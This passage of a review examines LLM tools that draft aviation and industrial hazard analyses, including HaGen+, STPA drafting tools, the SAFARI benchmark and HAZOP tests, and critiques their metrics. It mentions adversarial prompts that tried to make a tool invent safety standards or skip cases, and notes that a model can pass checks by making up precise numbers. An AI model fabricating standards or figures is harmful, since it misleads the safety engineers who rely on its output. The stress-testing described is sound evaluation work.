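In HaGen+, an algorithm chooses the factors and the LLM only writes the text. Pietrantuono (2021), in *Automated Hypotheses Generation via Combinatorial Causal Optimization*, had framed the task as a search for plausible combinations of causes that differ from the known ones. He tried four standard evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter a set of candidates and keep the best. The algorithms found some useful combinations among many bad ones.

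Pietrantuono (2023), in *An Evolutionary Strategy for Automatic Hypotheses Generation inspired by Abductive Reasoning*, then designed a search specifically for this problem and called it evolutionary abduction (EVA). Abduction means reasoning from an effect back to its possible causes, as a doctor does from a symptom. EVA starts with random combinations and has three ways of changing them:

- The factual operator adds, replaces or deletes a few causes. It takes new ones from other candidates or from past reports.
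- The analogical operator builds a combination with the same structure as a known case, for example two weather causes and one human cause.
- The hypothetical-cause operator works like the factual one but can draw on any permitted value, including values that no past report contains.

After each round, EVA scores the combinations for plausibility and novelty, keeps the best and starts again. Pietrantuono tested it on 4,470 ASRS records, using a tenth of them as background knowledge. He measured how far each combination was from the nearest real record that EVA had not been given, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). EVA averaged 0.31 with its better settings and 0.42 with its worse ones, while the four standard algorithms averaged between 0.88 and 0.91.

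This scale is the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of two records' distinct entries that appear in both. HaGen+ also uses it to enforce novelty, by requiring a distance of more than 0.1 from past events. This threshold is low. If a candidate and an old report have 14 entries each and differ only in that one has "dusk" where the other has "night", they share 13 of 15 distinct entries. The distance is then 1 − 13/15 = 0.13, so the candidate passes.

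### The plausibility score

The score measures how much of a hypothesis has a precedent. For a hypothesis with p causes, the algorithm takes every single cause, every pair, every group of three and so on, and checks whether past reports contain it at least once together with the chosen outcome. The number of groups of size k that pass is δₖ, and C(p,k) is the number of possible groups of that size. Mascia and colleagues print two formulas for the plausibility π with an equals sign between them:

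π = δ₁/C(p,1) + δ₂/C(p,2) + … + δₚ/C(p,p)

π = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₚ) / (2ᵖ − 1)

The paper's example has two causes, a and b, and an outcome t. In past reports, t occurs with a alone and with a and b together, but not with b alone. One of the two single causes therefore has a precedent, as does the only pair, so δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ = 1. The first formula gives 1/2 + 1/1 = 1.5, which is the paper's answer. The second gives (1 + 1)/(2² − 1) = 2/3.

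The two forms are not equal, because the first can go as high as the number of causes and the second never exceeds 1. The paper also describes the score in words as an average fraction, which would give a third value, 0.75. Pietrantuono printed only the second form in 2023, so that is probably the intended one, even though the worked example uses the first. The example is also impossible, because any report that contains a, b and t also contains b and t, so b can't be without a precedent. In a case that could occur, each cause has appeared with the outcome but the two have never appeared together. Then δ₁ = 2 and δ₂ = 0, so the first form gives 1 and the second gives 2/3.

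The choice of formula can change which hypothesis an analyst reads first. A two-cause hypothesis whose causes have precedents both singly and together scores 2 on the first formula and 1 on the second. Suppose a four-cause hypothesis has precedents for all four single causes, all six pairs and one of the four groups of three, but not for the full combination. It scores 1 + 1 + 1/4 + 0 = 2.25 on the first formula and 11/15, or 0.73, on the second. The first formula therefore ranks the four-cause hypothesis higher, while the second reverses the order. Pietrantuono knew that the second formula favours short hypotheses, and he corrected for this by scaling the score down when a hypothesis is shorter or longer than the average past record. Anyone who ranks scenarios with the code Mascia and colleagues have published should check which formula it uses.

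Mascia and colleagues make clear that neither formula estimates a probability. A pair of causes counts the same whether it appears in one report or a thousand. A factor that appears alongside an outcome also isn't necessarily its cause. Darkness, for example, will appear in many diversion reports simply because many aircraft fly at night. The researchers hope to base a later score on causal knowledge of aviation.

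### How often the tool produced a usable record

The researchers drew 10,000 ASRS reports at random and dropped those with no recorded outcome, which left 9,964. They held out 1,993 for testing. They tried three small language models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5. They ran each model with and without three past reports in the prompt as examples, and with and without fine-tuning (extra training) on 1,000 past reports, which made twelve configurations. Each configuration generated 200 scenarios, 20 for each of ten outcomes.

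The ten outcomes are a strange set for a hazard tool because only one, "physical injury / incapacitation", directly names harm. Others include "general maintenance action", "flight canceled / delayed" and "none reported / taken". The set omits "aircraft damaged", which the paper uses to introduce the tool. The researchers also left out the fields that describe a second aircraft, partly to keep the prompt short and partly because such events are rare. A collision like the one near Reagan National Airport would be hard to describe with the remaining fields.

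A scenario failed if it broke the required format, left out a required field, used a value that was not on the list or had the wrong outcome. These are the failure rates:

| Model | No examples | Three examples | Fine-tuned, no examples | Fine-tuned, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 13% | 97% | 12% |
| Ministral-8B | 47% | 23% | 98% | 81% |
| Phi-3.5 | 39% | 43% | 86% | 81% |

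Mascia and colleagues report that adding examples improved validity by about 52%. Averaged over all three models, with and without fine-tuning, the share of valid scenarios rose from 38% to 58%. Most of the gain came from the fine-tuned models, which tended to write scenarios for a different outcome than the one requested. Examples raised their valid share from 6% to 42%. For the models without fine-tuning, the valid share rose from 70% to 74%, a gain of about 5%. The failure rate of Llama, the best of these, rose from 4% to 13% with examples. Someone who read only the 52% figure might add examples to a model that performed better without them.

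The researchers nevertheless chose Llama with examples and no fine-tuning as the standard version of HaGen, because its scenarios looked more like real reports. This version failed 5% to 25% of the time, depending on the outcome. HaGen+ reduced the failure rate to zero because its search can only pick permitted values and keeps the requested outcome. The researchers first had to fix EVA, which had been dropping candidates for some outcomes, so that its best answers for three of the ten came from early rounds. They made it keep improving candidates for all ten.

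These rates are weak evidence of how a current LLM would perform, because the three models are small and date from 2024. A newer model would very likely make fewer formatting errors. The failure rate also misses scenarios that are correctly formatted but make no operational sense.

### What closeness to a past report can show

To measure realism, the researchers compared each scenario with all 1,993 held-out reports and kept the best match. They measured the match between factors by Jaccard distance. Llama averaged 0.80 without examples and 0.54 with them. If a scenario and a report have 14 entries each, a distance of 0.80 means that about five entries match, and 0.54 means about nine. Fine-tuned Llama without examples averaged 0.44, but only five of its 200 attempts produced valid scenarios that could be included in that average.

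The improvement from examples is large, but some of it may come from copying them. A model given three reports of diversions can reuse their factors, and common combinations of factors will also appear in the held-out reports. The study does not measure how much of each scenario was copied from its examples.

For the narratives the researchers used BARTScore, a measure from Yuan and Neubig (2021), in *BARTScore*. A language model called BART reads a reference text, here a real report, and calculates how probable the generated text would be as a version of it. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) gives the formula:

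BARTScore = (1/N) × Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, r)

Here r is the reference, yₜ is one token (a word or part of a word) of the generated text, and N is the number of tokens. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so scores are negative, and a score nearer zero means a closer match. HaGen's narratives averaged −4.18, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1.5% per token. The study doesn't include a score for one real report against another, so it is hard to know whether −4.18 is good. With HaGen+, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.12 to 0.02, which makes the tool more predictable but doesn't show that its narratives are good.

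HaGen's factors were significantly closer to real reports than random combinations were, but the researchers found no significant difference between HaGen and the six evolutionary and causal methods they tested against it, including EVA. So the LLM has learned something about which factors occur together in real incidents, but so have simpler algorithms that cannot write a narrative.

An analyst looking for new hazards wants scenarios that differ from past reports, up to a point, but this measure penalises difference. A scenario that repeated a held-out report exactly would get a perfect Jaccard distance of 0, although a safety manager who had read the report would learn nothing from it. A hazard without precedent would score badly. For example, before October 2018, a narrative of how MCAS could bring down a 737 MAX would probably have had no close match in ASRS. The plausibility score also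 favours scenarios with precedents, since EVA earns marks for finding them.

Mascia and colleagues acknowledge that the database also introduces bias. People report to ASRS voluntarily, about events they noticed and survived, so catastrophes are under-represented in both the material the tool learns from and the reports used to test it.

The researchers partly answer this by calling the test conservative, because a scenario that matches no held-out report may still be plausible. They accept that expert ratings could identify such scenarios, but no expert rated the scenarios in this study. They are right that a low score doesn't prove a scenario is bad, but their answer doesn't address high scores, which may go to scenarios that every analyst has already listed.

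The researchers also respond that the tool only proposes candidates, and that qualified analysts review each one, classify it and decide whether it belongs in the hazard log. They therefore place HaGen at the lowest level of autonomy in the European aviation regulator's scheme for AI. This is a fair response to the criticism that the tool might put nonsense into an assessment. But the tool's value then depends on how many candidates an analyst has to read to find one worth adding, which the study did not measure.

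## Drafting a hazard analysis from a system description

An aircraft that has never flown has no incident reports to sort or recombine. Analysts working on a new electric air taxi, for example, have to use its requirements, drawings and plan of operations to work out what could go wrong. An LLM can draft this analysis because it can read the system description and learned a good deal of general engineering in training. The completeness of the draft depends largely on how much of the method the analysts leave to the model.

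### The trouble with a single prompt

The simplest approach is to paste the system description into an LLM and ask it to list the hazards. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, explains why this works poorly for safety engineering. LLMs quickly produce plausible candidates, but the format varies and reviewers struggle to trace an item back to the input behind it. Suppose a list for an aircraft's wheel brakes includes "brakes overheat". A reviewer can't tell whether this came from the design's heat limits or from the general fact that brakes get hot. If the designers later change the brake material, reviewers won't know which items to recheck.

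An LLM's answer to a single prompt also tends to be incomplete. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (Chen and Fleming, 2026) gives two reasons. An LLM generates likely text, and without a fixed order for working through the system, it has no criterion for when a list is complete. A long list can also exceed the limit on answer length, so the LLM stops before finishing it. Raising the limit would solve only the second problem.

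*Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic* (Clegg, Habli and McDermid, University of York, 2024) describes using a customised GPT-4 to build fault trees from short descriptions of four systems, including the wheel brakes in ARP4761. Each system was analysed 15 to 20 times. For the brakes, the model correctly separated the two hydraulic systems and added sensible faults such as a stuck valve, but it never included the emergency brakes unless someone prompted it again. Leaving out this backup errs on the safe side, because it makes a total loss of braking look more likely than it is. But the analysis also omits the ways the emergency brakes could themselves fail or cause harm.

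The model made the opposite error when analyzing a cabin air system. The backup needed both of its packs to work, but the model treated it as lost only if both failed. If each pack failed once in 10,000 hours, the correct probability of losing the backup would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, while the model's logic would give 10⁻⁸.

Clegg and colleagues usually expected to correct the model five to ten times, and the errors could differ between runs. They still found using the model faster than drawing the trees by hand, provided the analyst already understood the system. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer logical errors. But *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) also found weaknesses in stand-alone STPA analyses by ChatGPT and Gemini.

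### Splitting the work into stages

Fraunhofer IKS's alternative is a tool called the HARA Assistant, after "hazard analysis and risk assessment", the name several industries use for this work. An engineer gives it a short description of the system, and the LLM derives requirements for what the system should do. The engineer corrects these before the tool continues. For wheel brakes, the LLM might list stopping after landing but omit holding the aircraft still on a sloping apron. An engineer can add that function in a minute at this stage, but someone reading a finished list of eighty hazards might not notice that all the parking hazards are missing.

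The tool then proposes hazards under standard categories, and the engineer removes duplicates and irrelevant ones. Finally, the tool suggests ratings for severity, exposure, probability and avoidability, and calculates a safety integrity level, which determines how strong the safeguards must be. Aviation analysts would have to replace this last stage, because severity classes in an FHA do not depend on exposure.

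SafeTRANS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, a short summary of the same line of work, describes a test of a related tool on a factory case in which people and robots work together. The tool also used retrieval-augmented generation, drawing on safety documents. It produced a better hazard list than an ordinary LLM and took less of the experts' time than a traditional workshop, but its list was less complete than one that experts produced alone. The test covered one limited case, so the direction of these results is more informative than their size.

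STPA particularly suits this kind of staging because it already consists of separate steps that build on each other. It also produces a lot of text. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 UCAs, one of each of the four types per control action, and 320 loss scenarios, which describe how a UCA or hazard could come about. In the paper's free, open-source software, engineers define the losses, hazards and control structure, and an LLM, GPT-4o, drafts the rest. The software stores every item with its links, so an engineer can trace a requirement back to the loss it is meant to prevent.

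The researchers tried it on the wheel-brake example in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. They gave GPT-4o a picture of the control structure, the lists of losses and hazards, and a few sample UCAs, and asked for 50 more. Each UCA had to name the controller, the type, the action, the context and a hazard. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the 50 correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. Of 50 loss scenarios, they judged 49 correct and useful, 1 correct but useless, and none incorrect.

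The loss-scenario score is less impressive than it looks because the list of hazards included several that the handbook had taken from other systems, such as a satellite that cannot collect scientific data. GPT-4o attached 22 of its 50 scenarios to these hazards, and the judges rated all 22 correct and useful. One reads, in full, "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection." Raeisdanaei and colleagues reply that STPA allows a scenario to lead to a hazard without passing through a UCA. That is true, but hazards from other systems don't help an engineer working on wheel brakes. If those 22 scenarios are not counted as useful, the useful share falls to 27 of 50, or 54%.

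A stored link can also be wrong. In one UCA printed in the paper, the brake control unit fails to engage automatic braking. GPT-4o linked this to aircraft flying too close together, when it should have linked it to the aircraft leaving the runway. Software can confirm that every UCA has a link, but a person has to check that the link makes sense. The researchers also acknowledge that the study was small and that the handbook may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

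Asking for a fixed number of UCAs doesn't specify which control actions to cover, so the LLM could write a dozen UCAs about applying the brakes and none about releasing them. A checklist helps, but the LLM has to follow it every time. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that LLMs were effective at exploring UCAs when they followed a list of six ways an action can go wrong.

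### How Constitutional Meta-STPA drafts an analysis

Researchers at Iowa State University took that responsibility away from the LLM. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, describe a tool called Constitutional Meta-STPA, in which an ordinary program decides what to examine and the LLM writes the content. The "constitution" is a set of written rules that the program adds to the prompt. "Meta" refers to the way the researchers derived some of those rules, which was to apply STPA to the tool itself. An analysis proceeds as follows:

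1. The engineer writes a description of the system and lists candidate control actions. An optional aviation starter pack suggests common losses, hazards and controllers.
2. The LLM lists the losses to prevent, and then the hazards that could lead to them.
3. The LLM drafts the control structure, including each controller and the actions it can take.
4. The program creates one slot for every combination of controller, action and UCA type. The LLM has to fill each slot with a UCA or a reason why that type does not apply.
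5. For every UCA, the program creates another slot, in which the LLM writes a safety constraint (a requirement that would prevent the UCA).
6. The program runs eight automatic checks on the result.
7. If the engineer has chosen several models, each does its own analysis and the program compares them.
8. An export gate decides whether the tool may produce a PDF or send the report by email.

The engineer can review and change the results after each step, or let the tool run unattended.

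For the wheel brakes, take the brake control unit as the controller and "apply brakes" as the action. The LLM might fill the four slots like this, with numbers that are only placeholders:

| UCA type | Unsafe control action | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The unit does not apply the brakes after touchdown, although the crew has armed automatic braking | The unit shall begin braking within 1 second of touchdown |
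| Provided unsafely | The unit applies the brakes during take-off, after V1 | The unit shall not brake automatically while take-off thrust is set |
| Wrong time or order | The unit applies the brakes before the wheels have spun up, so they lock and the tyres burst | The unit shall not apply pressure until the wheels turn at 60 knots |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The unit releases the brakes while the aircraft is still moving fast | The unit shall keep braking until the aircraft slows to 20 knots or the crew takes over |

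Each constraint is reasonable by itself, but on a flooded runway the wheels may skim over the water and spin up late, so the wheel-speed requirement could prevent the aircraft from braking within a second. The Airbus A320 that overran after a delay in reverse thrust had software with a similar condition. The program creates a separate slot for each constraint, so an engineer has to notice when two conflict.

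The number of slots is the number of control actions multiplied by four. Suppose the control structure has two controllers, a crew that can press the pedals, arm automatic braking and disarm it, and a control unit that can apply the brakes and release them to stop a skid. These five actions produce 20 slots. If the LLM marks "applied too long" as not applicable to arming and disarming because they take only a moment, it writes 18 UCAs and then 18 constraints.

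### Automatic checks, model comparison and the export gate

Two of the eight checks test whether the analysis covers every listed action and all four UCA types. The other six test whether it includes confidence ratings with evidence, recognised standards, measurable constraints, a named controller for each constraint and a statement of limitations, and whether it avoids overconfident claims. For example, a constraint that requires "timely" braking fails because it has no measurable limit such as "within 1 second".

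Such checks are good at removing empty wording, but they don't test whether one second is the right limit. An LLM can pass them by making up a precise number, which a reviewer may trust more than a vague word. Someone also has to maintain the checks on standards. The tool's rule on citing standards gives ARP4754A and ARP4761 as its main safety-process examples for civil aircraft, although both editions are out of date.

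An early version of the model comparison matched items by their identifiers and reported complete disagreement when two models merely used different names for the same controller. The current version matches items by the words they share, ignoring common words such as "the". It scores each pair by Jaccard similarity, which is 1 minus the Jaccard distance that HaGen+ uses, and accepts a match above 0.4. "Control unit fails to apply brakes after landing" and "No wheel braking following touchdown" describe the same problem but score zero because they share no words.

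Tetteh and colleagues compared the items again using a language model that recognises similar meanings, and the share of UCAs that matched rose from 22% to 75%. Most of the disagreement an engineer would have seen was therefore probably about wording. They treat 75% as an upper limit, since two sentences can be close in meaning and still describe different hazards.

The export gate blocks the PDF and the email if the checks find any error, unless the engineer writes a justification, which the tool saves. The engineer can always open the working files to fix the error. The tool also records the model, its settings, and digital fingerprints of the description, the rules, and every prompt and answer. These records partly address the FAA's concern about models that change without warning, because an assessor who repeats a run can see whether the answers differ.

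### What the slots guarantee

With slots, the LLM cannot silently skip a listed action or one of the four UCA types. This improves on asking for 50 UCAs, but a filled slot can still contain very little. When DeepSeek's model returned incomplete answers for eight slots, the tool marked them "not applicable" and continued. The log records the reason, but someone reading only the table could assume the model had considered those eight cases and ruled them out.

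Each slot also has room for only one UCA, although an action can be unsafe in the same way in several contexts. Applying the brakes is unsafe both after V1 and in the air just before touchdown. An LLM that fills the "provided unsafely" slot with the take-off case may never mention the landing case. A human team can list both. In an air-taxi study at the University of Warwick, for example, experts numbered their UCAs so that one action and type could have several entries.

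The most serious gap arises earlier, when the LLM drafts the control structure. Suppose the description never mentions the mechanics, who can disable a faulty brake before a flight and return it to service later. Those two actions should have produced eight more slots, but the report will show 20 of 20 filled, and every automatic check can pass. The checks would also miss the omission of the emergency brakes, which GPT-4 kept leaving out at York.

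Tetteh and colleagues' own results suggest that control structures vary a great deal between models. They ran models from five companies on a car's automatic emergency brakes, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. The average number of UCAs per system ranged from 45 for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4. The totals for individual runs are all multiples of four, so they appear to count four slots per control action, including those marked "not applicable". If so, GPT-4o listed about 11 control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 about 46, from the same descriptions. For the drone alone, the averages over three runs were 60 UCAs for Meta's Llama 3.3 and 212 for Claude Sonnet 4.

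The researchers interpret the higher numbers as greater thoroughness. They may be right, but a model can also reach a high number by splitting one action into several or by adding controllers that hardly matter. An expert would have to examine the structures to tell which happened. Either way, an airline or manufacturer that switched models could get an analysis several times longer or shorter even if the design hadn't changed.

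Asking more than once makes the LLM less likely to miss a component. Chen and Fleming tested this on descriptions of 100 patented systems. They asked several LLMs to list all the sensors, controllers and actuators in a description, then asked again in different words and combined the answers. Recall rose from 65.6% with one question to 92.1% with four. The combined list also includes wrong items and several names for the same part, so the LLM then votes on which to keep.

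If every question had the same independent chance p of finding a component, n questions would find 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of the components. With p = 0.656 and n = 4, that is 98.6%, leaving 1.4% unfound. In fact 7.9% went unfound, more than five times as many. Some components are evidently hard for the LLMs to find however often someone asks, so a fifth or sixth question would probably add little. Chen and Fleming also observed that the gains level off, and attribute the remaining errors to ambiguous language. Their method assumes that the document contains everything relevant, so repeated questions won't produce the mechanics if the description doesn't mention them.

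### What the tests of the tool measured

The constitution has 21 principles for writing an analysis, such as stating a confidence level, and 8 for the tool itself, such as logging every request to the LLM. Tetteh and colleagues derived those 8 by treating the LLM, the checks, the comparison step, the export gate and the engineer as controllers and asking how their actions could be unsafe. For example, someone might email a report with unresolved errors, which the export gate exists to prevent.

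The researchers then gave the tool a description of itself and used keyword searches to see which principles appeared in its analysis. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 18 of the 21 writing principles and all 8 of the machinery principles. A weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, recovered 12 writing principles and 3 machinery principles. The researchers concluded that the model's ability, rather than the wording of the principles, limits the result.

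However, both pairs had the full constitution in their prompts, so the stronger pair may partly have been repeating its prompt. The weaker pair's results are some evidence against that explanation. It recovered 6 of the 8 machinery principles with no constitution at all, and with the full constitution it recovered none in its analyses of the car brakes, the pump and the drone. Models therefore seem to find some of these hazards because they are analysing an AI tool. But Tetteh and colleagues report the stronger pair's scores only with the principles in the prompt, so 8 of 8 probably overstates what those models would find without them.

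One early result failed to replicate. In an exploratory run, the tool recovered more of the eight machinery principles as the constitution became stronger, and all eight only with the strongest version. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the randomness settings fixed, the weaker pair recovered 6 principles with no constitution and 3 with the full one. Over three repeats the averages were 4.7 and 3.0, and the researchers attributed most of the variation to chance. Expanding the description from 227 to 490 words, without adding any components, raised the score from 3 to 8. Counting the principles in the text is therefore a poor way to measure the quality of an analysis.

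The strongest evidence for the constitution comes from 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a safety standard or skipping a UCA type. The researchers scored each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (safe). With the 21 writing principles, the average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85, and the share of requests handled fully safely rose from 10% to 80%. With a general set of principles for a helpful and honest assistant, the average rose only to 1.05. Specific instructions about hazard analysis appear to work much better than general ones, although the researchers wrote both the principles and the scoring rules.

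All these results measure whether the tool follows its procedure, states its uncertainty and avoids making things up. They do not show whether it found the real hazards of the brakes, the pump or the drone. Tetteh and colleagues had no reference set of hazards established independently of the tool, and no practising safety engineers scored the analyses. The researchers call expert calibration the most important validation still to be done.

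### Aircraft functional hazard assessments and air taxis

Very few published studies use an LLM to draft an aircraft FHA. One example is Katabathula's (2025) master's thesis at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, *Development of a method for generating System-specific failure cases using artificial intelligence*. It connects an LLM to an abstract model of an aircraft system and has the LLM generate failure conditions for a function, using a framework meant to comply with industry standards. The LLM runs locally, which helps a manufacturer keep its designs confidential. The thesis's public summary does not report how many failure conditions were correct or missing, so it is evidence that engineers can build such a tool but provides little evidence of whether they could rely on it.

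The slot method could be adapted to an FHA. A program could create a slot for each combination of function, way of failing and phase of flight. For example, "decelerate on the ground" can fail completely, partly, at the wrong time or without anyone noticing, and it matters during landing, rejected take-offs and taxiing. That makes 4 × 3 = 12 slots, one of which would cover brakes that fail on landing without a warning. As with control actions, a function missing from the list would get no slots. The analyst would still have to check the severity class of each failure condition.

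Published evidence from other industries is not much stronger. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark based on industrial hazard analyses, describes earlier LLM work in safety engineering as mainly case studies and individual systems. *SAFARI* is one of several recent attempts to compare AI drafts with expert analyses.

Human experts produced the most detailed STPA work on air taxis. In *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed flights by electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft between London Heliport and Silverstone. STPA specialists from Warwick worked with the UK regulator, operators, manufacturers, air traffic service providers and helicopter pilots. They identified 317 UCAs and studied 110 in detail, which led to 377 causal factors and 432 requirements. After ranking the requirements and removing duplicates, they had 124 high-priority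 ones, 56 of which exposed gaps in existing regulations, policies or procedures. Elizebeth and colleagues describe research on applying STPA to these aircraft as limited.

Software did help rank the requirements. In a companion study, *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements*, Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues (2025) had experts rate each requirement and combined the ratings into a score. The score gives 40% weight to how thoroughly a requirement removes the cause, 30% to whether existing rules already cover it, and 15% each to cost and time. The program varies the ratings by 10% in repeated simulations to check whether the ranking changes. The findings contributed to CAP3141, a UK Civil Aviation Authority publication on the risks of these operations.

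The Warwick team needed to rank its UCAs because it had found more than it could follow up, and it did not study 207 of the 317 in detail. An LLM that drafted UCAs faster would add to that backlog unless it also helped experts decide which to study first.

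## How AI drafts compare with expert analyses

An airline or manufacturer considering one of these drafting tools would want to compare its output with an expert analysis of the same system. Researchers have run several such tests, mostly on cars and process plants. A full comparison would count the hazards that experts found but the model missed, the items the model got wrong, and the items that were useful. Most tests report only one or two of these counts, and they most often leave out the missed hazards.

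### A benchmark built from car-industry analyses

The largest test is *SAFARI*, which researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University published in September 2026. It contains 3,000 cases from hazard analyses that certified safety engineers wrote in workshops for real car projects. The analyses follow ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard. Two engineers reviewed each case for the benchmark and agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer resolved their disagreements.

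In every case, the malfunction is that the car produces drive force it should not. The situation varies, including the manoeuvre, road, weather, speeds and who else is nearby. The model receives eleven facts, including the failure mode and the resulting vehicle-level hazard. It describes the hazardous event, its consequences and the people at risk, then rates the risk and writes a safety goal.

The model therefore never has to discover that a car might accelerate by itself, so *SAFARI* can show how well LLMs work out the effects of a known malfunction in a particular situation, but not how often they miss a hazard. The aviation equivalent would be to give a model the failure condition "loss of braking without warning" and ask what happens on a short, wet runway.

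The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of the cases. They gave each model three solved cases before it answered. In a second run, they also told each model to write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting).

### Describing the hazardous event

Engineers can describe the same event in many ways, so the researchers had another LLM, Qwen3.6-Max, compare each answer with the engineers' text and mark it from 1 to 5, then rescaled the marks to 0 to 1. On a sample of 180 answers, its marks correlated strongly with those of certified engineers (rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.95). When GPT-5.5 marked the Qwen models' answers, it agreed with the engineers about as well as Qwen3.6-Max did, so Qwen3.6-Max probably wasn't favouring Qwen models.

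The researchers conclude that models often produce plausible accounts of hazards, but the models' scores only partly support this. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.60, scoring 0.97 for naming the people at risk, 0.63 for the physical consequences and 0.20 for the chain of events leading to the accident. No model scored above 0.20 on the chain of events, equivalent to 1.8 marks out of 5. The high score for people at risk is not very informative, because the input already states who is nearby and whether anyone is driving.

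The 0.20 may understate how well the models did. In one error that the researchers print, the engineers wrote that the car accelerates on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle ahead. The model left out the distance, which the scenario gave, but the scenario as printed mentions no slope, so the model had no basis for including it. If many of the engineers' texts contain details missing from the scenarios, no model could score well. The judge may also be too harsh. The correlations would not reveal this, because scores that were always one mark below the engineers' would still correlate perfectly with them.

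However, models often left out context such as curves, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and surrounding traffic. "The car accelerates and hits the vehicle ahead" could describe many of the cases, and it doesn't help an engineer decide whether the driver had time to brake, which matters for the next step.

### Rating severity and risk

ISO 26262 uses three ratings. Severity is how badly people could be hurt, exposure is how often the car is in that situation, and controllability is how well the driver or others can avoid the harm. A fixed table converts these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Cases below A are labeled QM, for "quality management", and need no special safety requirements.

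GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 for the ASIL, at 0.261. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over all the levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. Suppose engineers had rated 100 cases as 70 QM, 15 A, 10 B and 5 C. A tool that labelled every case QM, and so never found any risk, would be right 70% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.82 for QM and 0 for each of the other three levels, for a macro-F1 of 0.21. With labels spread like this, GPT-5.5's 0.261 would be only slightly better.

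The researchers also wrote some simple rules for comparison. For severity, the rules assign the highest rating whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and otherwise base it on the difference in speed. Nine models with two prompts each gave 18 combinations. The rules did better than 5 of them on the ASIL, 12 on severity and 13 on controllability, but worse than all 18 on exposure.

The researchers single out controllability as a bottleneck. In one case, a car was slowing down at 40 km/h while a pedestrian or cyclist crossed 33 metres ahead. Even at a constant speed, the car would have needed about three seconds to cover that distance. The engineers rated the case C1, meaning that drivers can usually avoid the harm. The model rated it C3, the worst rating, which alone raised the ASIL from B to D.

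That error would waste money on unnecessary safeguards. The opposite error, underrating a hazard, is more dangerous, and it became much more common when the models were asked to write out their reasoning. Across the nine models, the share of ASIL A, B or C cases that the models labelled QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. Among cases that the engineers had rated C, the highest level in the benchmark, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

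Overall accuracy nevertheless rose for at least six of the nine models. One of the Qwen models improved from 24% to 53%, the highest accuracy in the study. QM seems to be the most common label in the benchmark, so a model that uses it more often will be right more often. A manufacturer that compared prompts by accuracy alone could easily choose one that makes the model miss more of the dangerous cases.

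### HAZOP without human intervention

Some researchers have instead asked models for a complete analysis. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments and a standard prompt. They then compared the resulting worksheets with one that experts had prepared.

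All four AI-drafted worksheets closely resembled the experts', with F1 similarity scores above 86%, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. A text can be very similar to the right answer and still be wrong. For example, "the pressure rises because the outlet valve fails closed" and "the pressure rises because the outlet valve fails open" differ by one word, but in an ordinary tank only the first makes sense.

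Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. If its share of valid scenarios fell within the reported range, a reviewer would have to reject 22 to 28 scenarios per worksheet to keep 7 to 13. The cheapest model produced a worksheet for about one cent, so nearly all the cost is the reviewer's time. The share of valid scenarios measures precision, so it doesn't measure how many of the experts' scenarios the models missed.

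Most of the safeguards the models proposed were procedures. In a process plant, that might mean telling an operator to watch a gauge when a relief valve would be more dependable. In aviation, favoring procedures could repeat Boeing's mistake of relying on pilots to counter MCAS.

These results look worse than those of the wheel-brake test by Raeisdanaei and colleagues, whose judges accepted most of GPT-4o's UCAs and nearly all of its loss scenarios. But in that test, people had already supplied the control structure and the hazard list, and the judges accepted even scenarios about satellites. In the HAZOP study, the model had to work out from a drawing how the plant operated. The gap probably reflects how much work people had done beforehand and how strict the judges were.

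Two papers for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026 are more encouraging but less specific. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) analysed a portable water production system. They split the HAZOP into several prompts, gave the model worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Experts on the system then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. The researchers present the LLM as a way to support early hazard identification, but also point out where caution is still necessary.

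Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, compared LLM-written hazard analyses, safety goals and safety requirements with those of experienced engineers. She found the LLMs promising for documentation, traceability and passing on knowledge, but not as a replacement for expertise. Both papers are evidence that specialists see a use for such drafts, but their findings are summarised without counts, so an assessor can't calculate an error rate from them.

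### Methods whose steps depend on one another

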